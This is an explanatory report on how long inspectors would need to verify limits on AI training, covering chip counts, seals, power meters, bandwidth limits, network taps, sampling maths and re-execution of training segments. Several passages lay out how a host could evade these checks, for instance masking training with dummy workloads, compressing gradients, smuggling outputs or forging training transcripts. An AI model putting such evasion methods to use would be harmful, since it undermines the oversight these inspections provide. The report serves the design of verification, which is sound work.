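# How long inspections take to verify limits on AI training

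## What inspectors must establish and how the time is counted

Limits on AI training are rules on how much computing a state or company may use to produce AI models, or on what it must report when it does so. Verification means checking whether the state or company follows these rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes two roles: one side tries to show credibly that it complies, and the other examines all the information it can get and draws its own conclusion. The inspecting body is the verifier, and the state or company it inspects is the host. The time to conclusion runs from the day the verifier's mandate starts to the day it has a finding it is willing to defend. The length of this period matters even with a cooperative host, because a finding that arrives after a forbidden model has gone into use is too late to prevent that use.

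### Training runs and the rules on them

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out close to random. During training, chips work through a large body of text. The model predicts what comes next, and software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats a very large number of times. A training run is one continuous use of many chips to produce or improve one model in this way. Its longest and most expensive stage is pre-training. In this stage, the model develops its basic capabilities from a dataset (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

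*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, counts the use of thousands of AI chips for several months as "large-scale". Chips in such numbers sit in data centres, such as the Stargate facility in Texas. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model there, according to the philosopher Wesley Holliday in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The size of a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, a 90-day run on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that, comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations, or 21.6 million chip-hours.

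A training run can be split across several sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

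Training leaves many records. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment of the run, and they keep the code, the dataset, a log of the error at each step and a schedule of which chips worked on what. Electricity meters and network equipment record the same activity from outside. The host holds most of this material and could alter it, so a verifier has to test the records as well as read them. One such test is re-execution, which means running a recorded piece of the computation again to see whether it gives the same result.

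Rules on training take three forms: a halt, a cap and a duty to declare. A halt bans training above some size for a period. The March 2023 open letter quoted by Nautilus asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Holliday, proposed a halt of perhaps ten years. They would enforce it by replacing ordinary AI chips with chips that can run existing models but not practically train new ones. Companies have also halted work voluntarily. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January.

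Outsiders can check a halt only if it sets a threshold in chips, hours or operations. A halt on models "more powerful than GPT-4" depends on a quality that nobody can measure until the model exists. According to UA.News, Anthropic's delay lets smaller internal research continue, so busy chips at the company during those weeks would not prove whether it was keeping to the delay.

A cap permits training as long as the total computing used to train a model stays below an agreed threshold. Scher and Thiergart chose a rule of this kind partly because the size of a pre-training run sometimes serves as a proxy for risk, and they cite the EU's AI Act of 2024 as an example of policy concerned with that size. To verify this, the verifier has to add up the computing used in every part of a run, wherever and whenever it took place.

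Under a duty to declare, the host may train what it likes but must report every run above a stated size. The typical breach is failing to report such a run. Declarations can also support other rules. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to test each new frontier model for how far it increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to delay large-scale deployment until they have dealt with any unmanageable risk. Baker and colleagues argue that, whatever the exact rule, much of the verifier's problem is to identify which models, data and code the host used. Inspections cannot establish whether a given threshold makes anybody safer.

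### Agreements as of December 2026

No binding international agreement on AI training appears to exist as of early December 2026. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, have been discussing other AI matters since the autumn. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they agreed in late September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a mechanism for reporting incidents was possible but did not expect comprehensive governance. One of them, the China specialist Paul Triolo, said both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents.

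Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Earlier that day, Trump had told the leaders there that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*), while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". Neither their content nor a date for negotiating them was public (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

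The most definite result covers the use of AI but not its training. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with even this agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

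Two other efforts come somewhat closer to inspection. In September, Trump signed an accord with AI companies that he called morally binding. Under it, the companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess compliance. The commitments listed in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) cover internal controls and audits but don't include a limit on training. Britain hopes for an international "pact" on AI at the G20 summit of November 2027, according to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays reporting by Politico. The pact would need American and Chinese approval.

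There are no treaty inspections of AI training to time, so durations for AI have to come from estimates and from investigations at companies. The timelines of completed inspections come from arms control.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a host submits a declaration that lists four data centres and two training runs, both below the cap. The declaration is correct if the four sites hold the declared chips and the two runs were as small as declared. It is complete if the host has left out nothing it had to declare. Inspectors can confirm every line and still know little about whether the declaration is complete.

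Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task in nearly the same way, into declared (self-reported) and undeclared uses of large-scale computing. For declared uses, the verifier checks that models and their outputs came about as the host claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. For undeclared uses, it has to account for all the work done in the data centres it knows of, and rule out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Known data centres need this check because a host could declare every site and still leave out some of the runs.

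Inspectors can check correctness by opening, counting or rerunning things that exist. Completeness is harder to verify because it means that no run was concealed, and an honest host has no document to produce for a run it never carried out. A single concealed run would disprove completeness, but inspectors can't fully prove it however many clean visits they make. They can only reduce the scope for an undetected violation.

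For known data centres, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier tests the registry, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. For example, a centre with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the smallest forbidden run needs 5 million, the verifier has to confirm a little over 9.4 million, or about 65% of the total. If the host has ten such centres that can train jointly, the total rises to 144 million but the forbidden run still needs only 5 million, so the verifier has to confirm about 97%. Applying the 65% standard to each centre separately would leave enough chip-hours unexplained for ten forbidden runs.

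The same subtraction fails for hidden sites, because the verifier does not know the total to subtract from.

### From mandate to finding

The time inspectors need to reach a conclusion divides into five phases. The right-hand column of the table shows how much of each phase would remain under the most favourable conditions.

| Phase | What happens | What remains if the host agrees to everything and the verifier lacks nothing |
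|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The verifier recruits staff, obtains equipment and negotiates access; the host draws up its declaration | The time the host needs to compile a true declaration |
| Access | The verifier gives notice, travels and enters the site | Travel |
| Collection | Inspectors count chips, install cameras, copy logs and checkpoints, and interview staff | Any period of observation that the rule makes necessary |
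| Analysis | Analysts compare records with one another and with meter readings, and re-run samples | Computing steps that must follow one another |
| Resolution of discrepancies | The verifier questions the host about mismatches and checks the answers | Each round of question, answer and check |

These phases overlap. Analysts can work on the logs from one site while colleagues count chips at the next, and a team may have to go back to collect more if the logs don't match. Adding up the five durations would therefore overstate the total, which is the time taken by the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it.

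The right-hand column separates inherent delay from procedural delay. Inherent delay is the time an inspection would still take if the host agreed to everything at once and staff and equipment were ample. The rest is procedural delay (notice periods, negotiation, recruitment, paperwork, votes), which the parties could change. If a treaty gives the host five days' notice and then has inspectors watch an idle data centre for thirty days, the five days are procedural and the thirty are inherent, because a larger team could not shorten the watch. By contrast, most of the time needed to read 3,000 log entries depends on staffing, since thirty inspectors can finish in a tenth of the time that three need.

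Hosts usually insist on managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect their secrets, and negotiating those limits can take a long time. The test counts all of that time as procedural delay, which looks odd because few real hosts would waive the protection. Harack and colleagues call the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they examine. A delay is procedural if people set it and could shorten it, but it can still serve a purpose.

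Some of the equipment inspectors would need has not been built yet. Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research first. They thought one version of a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and oversees its work could be ready in less than two years. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as not verifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need comparatively little preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear. Research time is best counted separately, before the mandate begins, so that research delays are not mistaken for slow inspections.

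### Confidence and sample size

A large host's records are too numerous for anyone to check every one, so a verifier draws a random sample. Let f be the share of items in violation. One item drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − f, and n items are all clean with probability (1 − f)^n. To find at least one violation with probability p, the verifier needs that second figure to be no more than 1 − p, which gives

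n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

To be 95% confident of finding at least one violation, inspectors must check a random sample of 299 items if 1% are in violation and 2,995 if 0.1% are. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the samples by only about half, to 459 and 4,603. The workload therefore depends far more on how small a violation inspectors want to catch than on how confident they want to be.

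The formula depends on conditions that a host might undermine. The host must be unable to choose or predict the sample. Each check must also detect any violation in the item; if inspectors miss half the violations in the items they check, the required sample rises from 299 to 598. The list must be long compared with the sample, because if a list of 1,000 items contains a single bad one, inspectors must check 950 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Since the sample comes only from the list, a flawless result is evidence that the declared items are correct, but not that the list is complete, unless the list covers every chip-hour the host has.

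If inspectors find no violations in a sample of 299 items, they can conclude that the check would have had at least a 95% chance of finding one had 1% or more of all the items been in violation. This does not mean that the host is 95% likely to be honest. Every conclusion in verification likewise states a level of confidence about a violation of a stated size, even where the final report words it more plainly.

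The rule, the size of the host and the period under review determine the share f. In the ten data centres above, a forbidden run of 5 million chip-hours takes up about 3.5% of one month's total, and 85 randomly chosen chip-hours are enough for 95% confidence, provided that inspectors can establish beyond doubt what the chip was doing in each. If the same run is spread over twelve such months, its share falls to 0.29% and the sample needed rises to 1,034 chip-hours. A team that settles ten sampled chip-hours a day would need nine days for the smaller sample and 104 for the larger, with the same host, rule and cooperation. Some arms-control bodies also set a goal for how soon a violation must be detected, but nobody can say how long verification takes until p and f are fixed.

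## Data centres switched off or limited to running existing models

Verification is easiest at a declared data centre where the host has switched off its AI chips. Chips without power cannot train anything, so inspectors do not need to examine code, data or models. They confirm that the declared chips are present and off, then make sure they stay that way. In a milder form of halt, the site keeps serving users with existing models but trains no new ones. This is much harder to verify because the same chips can do both kinds of work, and an inspector standing next to a running server can tell that it is busy but not what it is computing.

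Inspectors could use existing methods to verify that a data centre has shut down, but they can't yet verify that one still running has stopped training. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged on 1 December that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The author claims no expertise and used AI agents heavily for the research, but William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote the October proposal for new chips, similarly told Nautilus that the tools were still in development and would probably need some time to become solid.

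### Confirming that the chips are off

Inspectors can use six measures at a switched-off site. Some answer a question on the first day, while others only start a record that someone has to keep reading.

| Measure | What it can establish on day one | What needs continued watching |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether the number of chips in the halls matches the declaration | Deliveries, repairs and removals |
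| Serial-number checks | Whether the sampled chips are the declared ones and not older or broken substitutes | Replacement chips, which need new entries on the list |
| Seals on racks and power switches | Nothing yet, since a seal only preserves the state of the site from that hour on | Whether anyone has broken or replaced a seal |
| Cameras | Nothing yet, apart from a view of doors and aisles | The footage and any gaps in it |
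| Power readings | Whether the site draws far less electricity than running chips would need | The load at every hour |
| Return visits | Nothing | Whether chips, seals and cameras are as the inspectors left them |

Scher and Thiergart write that the main purpose of physical inspections and cameras is to ensure that declared chips do not leave their data centres. A chip that has been removed could be used for training elsewhere, and monitoring the original site would not reveal it.

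Checking the serial numbers takes the most labour. A host could swap a printed label, so inspectors would also want to read the identifier stored inside the chip, which requires switching on individual servers under supervision. Inspectors can detect missing chips by sampling entries from the host's list and looking for those chips. They also have to sample places in the halls and check the chips there against the list, because the host may have left some off.

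### An example with 100,000 chips

Suppose the host declares 100,000 chips and ten teams check a random sample, each taking ten minutes per chip. That time is an assumption, and it has to cover finding the rack, sliding out the server, and reading and recording the number. By the sampling formula, checking 299 chips gives a 95% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of all the chips, and the ten teams would finish in about 5 hours. For the same chance of finding a problem that affects 0.1% of the chips, they would have to check 2,995, which would take about 50 hours. Checking all 100,000 would take 1,667 hours, or 69 days of work around the clock.

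The visit takes longer than the checks because it also includes a day for travel, half a day for entry and safety briefings, and three days to reconcile the lists. These three figures are also assumptions. If the teams work eight hours a day, checking the 2,995 chips takes a little over six days and the whole visit takes about eleven. With three shifts of ten teams, the checks take about two days and the visit less than seven.

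Extra staff don't speed up the reconciliation as much. Chips fail and go back to the manufacturer, so even an honest list of this length will contain errors. If 1% of the 2,995 sampled chips don't match the list, inspectors must trace about 30 discrepancies through repair tickets and shipping records, and sometimes wait for the manufacturer to reply. They have to resolve every discrepancy, because the 95% figure applies only if the sample contains no violations.

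Most of the eleven days are therefore procedural delay. A hundred teams would finish inspecting the larger sample in 5 hours, but travel and waiting for answers about individual chips would still add time.

### How many missing chips matter

Whether a smaller sample is enough for inspectors depends on what the missing chips could do, and therefore on what the rule prohibits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one detailed rule. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring,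 and smaller runs are unrestricted. Outside monitored facilities, nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the run achieves 40% of that, as assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours. The next table applies this figure to chips that have disappeared from the 100,000-chip site.

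| Missing chips | Time these chips need for 10^24 operations | Sample for a 95% chance of noticing | Time for ten teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 299 | 5 hours |
| 100 | 289 days | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 16 | 5 years | about 17,000 | about 285 hours |

Under the draft agreement, a sample of 299 chips would be too small. A host that had moved 200 chips elsewhere would have a 55% chance of passing the inspection, and those chips could complete a forbidden run in less than five months. A sample of 2,995 would almost certainly reveal that chips were missing. Increasing the sample to the 17,000 needed to detect 16 missing chips would do little more to prevent forbidden runs, because 16 chips would need five years to complete one. However, 16 chips could exceed the limit of 10^22 operations in about 18 days, so the draft's requirement of approval for middle-sized runs is much harder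 to verify than its ban on large ones.

Inspectors would have far less work if the halt covered only the largest models. Fithian estimated in Nautilus that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. That is at least 290 million chip-hours, more than 400 times the draft's limit. Training a model of that size on 1,000 missing chips would take more than thirty years, so the afternoon's inspection of 299 chips would be enough.

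Scher and colleagues deliberately chose their low threshold because nobody knows how large a run has to be before the model becomes dangerous, and they consider it far worse to set the limit too high than too low. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so a new run of that size would already be illegal. The low threshold means the verifier needs a sample ten times larger.

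### Keeping the site off

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count how the chips will be used next week. If the host switched all 100,000 back on, they would reach 10^24 operations in about seven hours. Weekly visits could not prevent this, and even daily visits might come too late. The verifier needs a signal within minutes, and the most obvious one is the site's electricity use.

If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts when running and perhaps 3 megawatts when switched off, for lighting, pumps and security. A restart of the whole site would be obvious on the main meter. But if the remaining load normally varies by 0.3 megawatts during the day, 200 chips could run without standing out. Meters on each hall or row of racks would make it harder to run chips undetected, and seals on the power switches would make it much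 harder.

Seals can be quick to attach. In a common Nvidia design, 72 chips share a rack, so the site has 1,389 racks. At an assumed five minutes per rack, ten teams would seal all of them in a little under twelve hours. But a plain seal only shows whether somebody has opened it, so either an inspector has to come back to check it or the seal has to be a type that sends a signal.

How long verification takes at a switched-off site depends on the claim. The verifier can report after one or two weeks that the site is off, and can repeat this each time it reads the meters. It cannot confirm that nobody trained there during a six-month halt until the six months are over. Even then, the finding covers only the declared site and does not rule out a covert project elsewhere.

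### Ruling out training at a running site

Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. In both inference and training, chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications with a model's weights, but training also changes the weights. To do this, each group of chips computes corrections, called gradients, from its share of the data, and the groups combine these before the next step. Inspectors can use this difference because gradients take up far more data than the text of requests and answers.

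Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, which is the amount of data the connections between them can carry per second. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection is enough for the text a model receives and produces, but not for the gradients that chips exchange during training.

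An outside connection of 10 megabits a second could carry about 312,000 tokens (word fragments) a second at four bytes each, enough for some 6,000 users receiving 50 a second each. Training a model with a trillion weights produces 2 terabytes of gradients at each step, at two bytes per weight. Sending these through the same connection once would take 18.5 days, and a training run normally needs many thousands of such exchanges.

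A host could weaken the limit's effect by compressing the gradients and exchanging them less often. If this reduced the traffic a thousandfold, one exchange would take 27 minutes and 10,000 would take about half a year. A group of 128 chips could also train a model without sending any gradients outside the group, reaching 10^24 operations after 226 days at the speed assumed above. Bandwidth limits therefore work well for enforcing a ban on models like GPT-6 Astra, but they are poorly suited to the draft agreement's threshold unless inspectors combine them with other measures.

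*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a new checkpoint before the host could finish uploading it to the servers that run models for users. Developers also improve many models by letting them attempt tasks and training them on the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts is ordinary inference, so a host could generate them at an inspected site and smuggle them out in users' traffic to train a model elsewhere. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the verifier recompute the site's outputs, which would reduce the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.01%.

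A network tap is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. nacicankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can fit taps to any existing AI data centre, either on its external connections or on those between its machines. This is an advantage over mechanisms built into chips, which can't be used until the chips are replaced or modified.

Inspectors can use a tap to check traffic without receiving all of it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the host keeps the full data and commits itself to it. Hosts commonly do this with fingerprints, short numbers computed from the data that change if anyone alters it. The verifier later picks random pieces of the record, and the host has to produce the matching data. The host cannot substitute a harmless version afterwards because its fingerprints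 wouldn't match. However, taps record nothing from before their installation, so they can't rule out earlier training.

Power sensors could help inspectors tell training from inference. During training, a site's electricity use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm, as thousands of chips compute and then exchange gradients in step. During inference, it follows user demand. A state could disguise training by giving the chips meaningless extra work, and Scher and Thiergart expect that this would make it difficult to tell workloads apart by power consumption. They are more optimistic if the host grants temporary access to its code. Inspectors could then record the power use of known workloads and compare other workloads with those records.

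*Trusted checking clusters.* Fingerprints show that a record is unchanged, but not whether it describes inference. To check that, the verifier re-executes sampled pieces of work on a separate set of computers. If it repeated one piece in a thousand from the site with 100,000 chips, it would need about 100 comparable chips of its own. These computers would hold the host's weights and its users' messages, so the host has to be sure that nothing leaks. The verifier also has to be sure that the host has not rigged the computers.

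Scher and Thiergart say that computing infrastructure trusted by both sides would be difficult to achieve. The fingerprint design is meant to avoid the need for it through repeated computation, cross-checks between machines and physical monitoring. Both sides would need to trust only simple analogue components, which they can inspect. In exchange, the design requires more equipment. Only attempts by skilled attackers to defeat it could show whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

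Once all of this is running, the remaining work again depends on the threshold. In 30 days, the site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10^24 operations uses less than 1% of them, so inspectors have to check 310 randomly chosen chip-hours to be 95% confident of detecting it. At ten a day, one team would need 31 days for every 30 days of operation and would never catch up. If the rule covered only runs like that of GPT-6 Astra, and a host used half its chips for one, five random chip-hours would have a 97% chance of including at least one from that run.

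### How long the equipment will take

Before a running site can be inspected in this way, engineers have to develop the equipment, both sides have to vet it, and someone has to install it. Published lead times mostly cover development. Scher and Thiergart think bandwidth limits need only minor modifications to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring, but they don't say how many months this would take. Their most definite figure is less than two years, for the tamper-resistant processor. These are rough estimates from 2024, based on the literature and conversations with experts.

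*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that its measures would take about a year to put into effect. It guesses that developers would then need at least another year to find algorithms that get around them, unless AI itself sped up the research. That would give governments two years to prepare something better. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the first generation of equipment to be perfect. But it fails if AI systems can find the workarounds in weeks. AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, so governments can't safely assume they would have the extra year.

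The taps need vetting because the host will worry that taps supplied by the verifier transmit its secrets, and the verifier will worry that taps supplied by the host omit traffic. One side could deliver more devices than necessary and let the other choose some at random to take apart. No stated lead time seems to allow for this, and governments could easily add months if they are slow to agree on a laboratory or a procedure.

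Installation looks more manageable. Dividing 100,000 chips into groups of 128 gives 782 groups. If fitting the equipment to one group takes two hours, ten teams would need about 156 hours, or about twenty eight-hour working days. The host could keep most groups in service during the installation.

Few people work on such equipment. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, nacicankaya reported that about 40 people attended a first workshop on verifying AI treaties, which the Future of Life Institute initiated, and that a consensus on what to build was only emerging. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day meeting on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, where they discussed sensors, repeated computation and other methods (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In August, Perrigo (2026) still wrote of "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building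 a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*.

In June 2026, the engineering firm Amodo Design published work on algorithms for verifying both inference and training. These algorithms are necessary, but they still have to run on devices that two rival governments accept.

Lucid Computing is further along commercially, but it sells a different product, which is hardware-generated proof of where an AI model ran. Its customers might want to know, for example, that their data stayed in the European Union. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the company has fifteen employees and closed a $13 million funding round on 4 November.

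Proof of location could shorten the chip inventory. In one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers signals from servers around the world, and the response times limit how far away it can be. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip at most 150 kilometres from the server, since light covers 300 kilometres in that time and the signal must travel both ways. The chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. A business customer may accept that risk more readily than a government facing a rival's intelligence service. The method cannot locate chips that are switched off, and it does not show whether a running chip is being used for training.

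In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a widely discussed scenario for delaying superintelligence until 2040, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, which the accompanying Verification Plan is meant to enforce. That leaves two to three years from December 2026, enough time for a processor that takes less than two years, if work started now and vetting went smoothly. However, the 2029 date is part of a scenario, and the project says Plan A is mainly a recommendation, not a prediction. Governments that wanted a halt next spring would have to start with the methods for checking that a site is switched off.

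### Replacing the chips

To make most of this monitoring unnecessary in the long run, the October 2026 proposal would have factories switch from ordinary AI chips to inference-only ones. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that some of these chips could have the weights of a single approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models soon make them obsolete. A pause on new models would remove this drawback.

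Under this plan, inspectors would check a chip's design instead of monitoring what it is doing. They could open a few sampled chips in a laboratory and compare them with the approved design. After that, they would only need to make sure that nobody swapped the chips. This would make a running site almost as easy to verify as one that is switched off. Part of the inspection would also move to the supply chain, where only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

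But this would not help in the first years. The older chips would go out of use gradually once production of the new ones had increased, at a pace that depends on the factories. A site with 100,000 old chips that received 5,000 replacements a month would need 20 months, and many sites would be competing for the same supply. Meanwhile, inspectors would have to use seals, taps and bandwidth limits to rule out training on the remaining chips, or keep those chips switched off. Fithian acknowledged in Nautilus that the plan needs rules for existing chips in the meantime, and that the authorities would first have to find and register the vast majority of them. He expects sales and tax records to help.

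The authors are confident because a violation would have to be large. They argue in Mint that to get significantly beyond GPT-6 Astra, a cheat would have to use hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while convincing the world that they were doing something else. This argument is persuasive for the first years of a pause. They also say that how long a pause can last depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. If better algorithms halved the computing needed every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 after three years and only about 100 after ten. Inspectors would then be looking for a violation nearly as small as those the draft agreement already addresses. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues want to restrict algorithm research as well as training.

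### Whether to start with inference

Several proposals would introduce checks on inference before checks on training. Under the draft agreement, inspectors first check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones, and they initially have ongoing physical access to do so. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a pause that the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing for inference for outside users. It treats this as a stopgap until other measures allow training to resume.

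This order makes technical sense because the approved model does not change, so a verifier can compare sampled answers with what the model produces on another machine. In training, the weights change after every step. The order also makes economic sense, because a country that can keep its AI services running gives up far less by agreeing to a halt. For this reason, David (in Somerville) thinks that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty more likely.

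However, inference can also contribute to better AI. Models write code, propose experiments and generate training data for later models. A company that reserved its chips for its own researchers could comply with a ban on training and still make progress towards the next model. Requiring it to serve outside users partly addresses this, but inspectors would then have to establish who the users are, which a sensor on a cable cannot measure. A running site also leaves the verifier less time than one that is switched off, because its chips are already powered and connected. Under the limit of 10^24 operations, a breach could be complete within a working day.

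A sensible order therefore depends on the threshold. If governments only want to prevent models larger than the present ones, bandwidth limits and frequent visits could give reasonable confidence fairly soon, and a long shutdown would be hard to justify just to remove the remaining doubt. But inspectors can't yet verify the limit in the draft agreement at a large site while it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists shutting chips off and monitoring their workloads as ways to control their use, and shutting off is the only one of the two that works for chips whose workloads nobody can verify. A site could then return to service one group of chips at a time, as the equipment for each group passed its tests.

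## Checking a declared training run from its records

Under a cap or a duty to declare, training is legal, so inspectors learn little from finding a data centre training a model. They have to establish that the run matches the model, data, code and amount of computing the host declared. Repeating the entire run would settle most of this, but it would take as much computing as the original, so the verifier repeats only a random sample.

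### Where the method comes from

Computer scientists first developed this technique so that developers could prove a model was their own work. Shavit (2023) adapted it to verify limits on training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* In this proposal, each AI chip saves fingerprints of the weights in its memory at random moments. The host keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the code and settings, the data in the order of use, and regular checkpoints. Inspectors later read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask the host for the transcript of the run that produced those weights. A different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same weights, so the fingerprints link the chip to one training history.

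Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. If the host has 100,000 chips and each saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 770 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about 3 × 10^23 operations, inspectors would need more than 24,000 inspections a year. Strictly, the calculation covers runs of at least twice these sizes, because a fingerprint saved before a run crossed the threshold can't show that it did.

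Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, would be enough for training runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Verifying the transcript is harder. A host that has broken the rules knows the true history of its model and may be willing to spend more on forging a transcript than it spent on the run itself. As Shavit noted, researchers have shown that dishonest developers can forge some published proofs of training. The proposal's goal for future methods is therefore to make checking a transcript cheap and to make forging one cost more than any host would pay.

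In their 2025 analysis, Baker and colleagues combine re-execution on physically secured chips, which establishes that the declared work is reproducible, with sensors that estimate the data centre's total work. The amount of declared work should match that total. The unsolved problems they list include testing for code and data designed to deceive a verifier who repeats only part of a run.

### One check from start to finish

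The check begins before training, when the host gives the verifier fingerprints of its code, its settings and, as far as it can know this in advance, the order of its data. The host also commits to a seed, a short number from which software generates the random starting weights. Without this commitment, a host could present one long run as several short ones, each starting where the previous one ended.

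During training, the host divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each. The checkpoints have to include the running averages that the software uses to scale its updates, because nobody could resume the run accurately without them. The host commits itself to these files by giving the verifier their fingerprints, but not the files themselves.

The verifier draws segments at random only after the host has committed itself, because a host that could predict the draw would compute those segments honestly and invent the others. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, suggest taking the random numbers from something that does not exist until then, such as the next block of a blockchain.

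The host then brings the files for the drawn segments to a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have vetted. In Shavit's version, the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. It checks the fingerprints, loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the recorded data and compares the resulting weights with those in the host's next checkpoint. The segment passes if the difference is within an agreed tolerance. The verifier sees only whether the segment passed or failed, so the weights and data stay secret.

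Once the record has passed, inspectors can use the same cluster to check it against the rule by counting operations, searching a sample of the data or testing the finished model. Scher and Thiergart write that re-running part of a training run can verify practically all of its properties.

A failed segment does not prove a violation. Engineers may have changed a software version midway, a chip may have made errors, or the tolerance may be too strict. The verifier would repeat the segment, ask the host for an explanation and test that explanation, for example by running the segment again with the older software. If no explanation makes the segment pass, inspectors have to treat the record as false or damaged and examine the segments around it. Nobody can set the length of this stage in advance because each explanation can raise more questions.

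### How long re-execution takes

Let r be the share of the run that the verifier repeats, T the length of the run, C the number of the host's chips and V the number of equally fast chips in the verifier's cluster. The time needed is

t = r × T × C / V.

A 90-day run on 100,000 chips uses 9 million chip-days. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 9,000 days, or almost 25 years, to repeat all of it. By the sampling formula, repeating 299 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of finding a false one if 1% are false. This takes less time if the host has divided the run into smaller segments.

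| Segments in the run | Length of each | Share repeated | Time for 299 segments on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 minutes | 2.99% | 269 days |
| 1,000,000 | 7.8 seconds | 0.0299% | 2.7 days |

Both rows have the same number of segments to check, but those in the lower row are a hundredth as long. The verifier could also finish sooner by using more chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 costs about $31 million, and one ten times as large would reduce the 269 days to 27. Dividing the run into shorter segments saves more time than this and requires no extra chips, but it depends on three assumptions.

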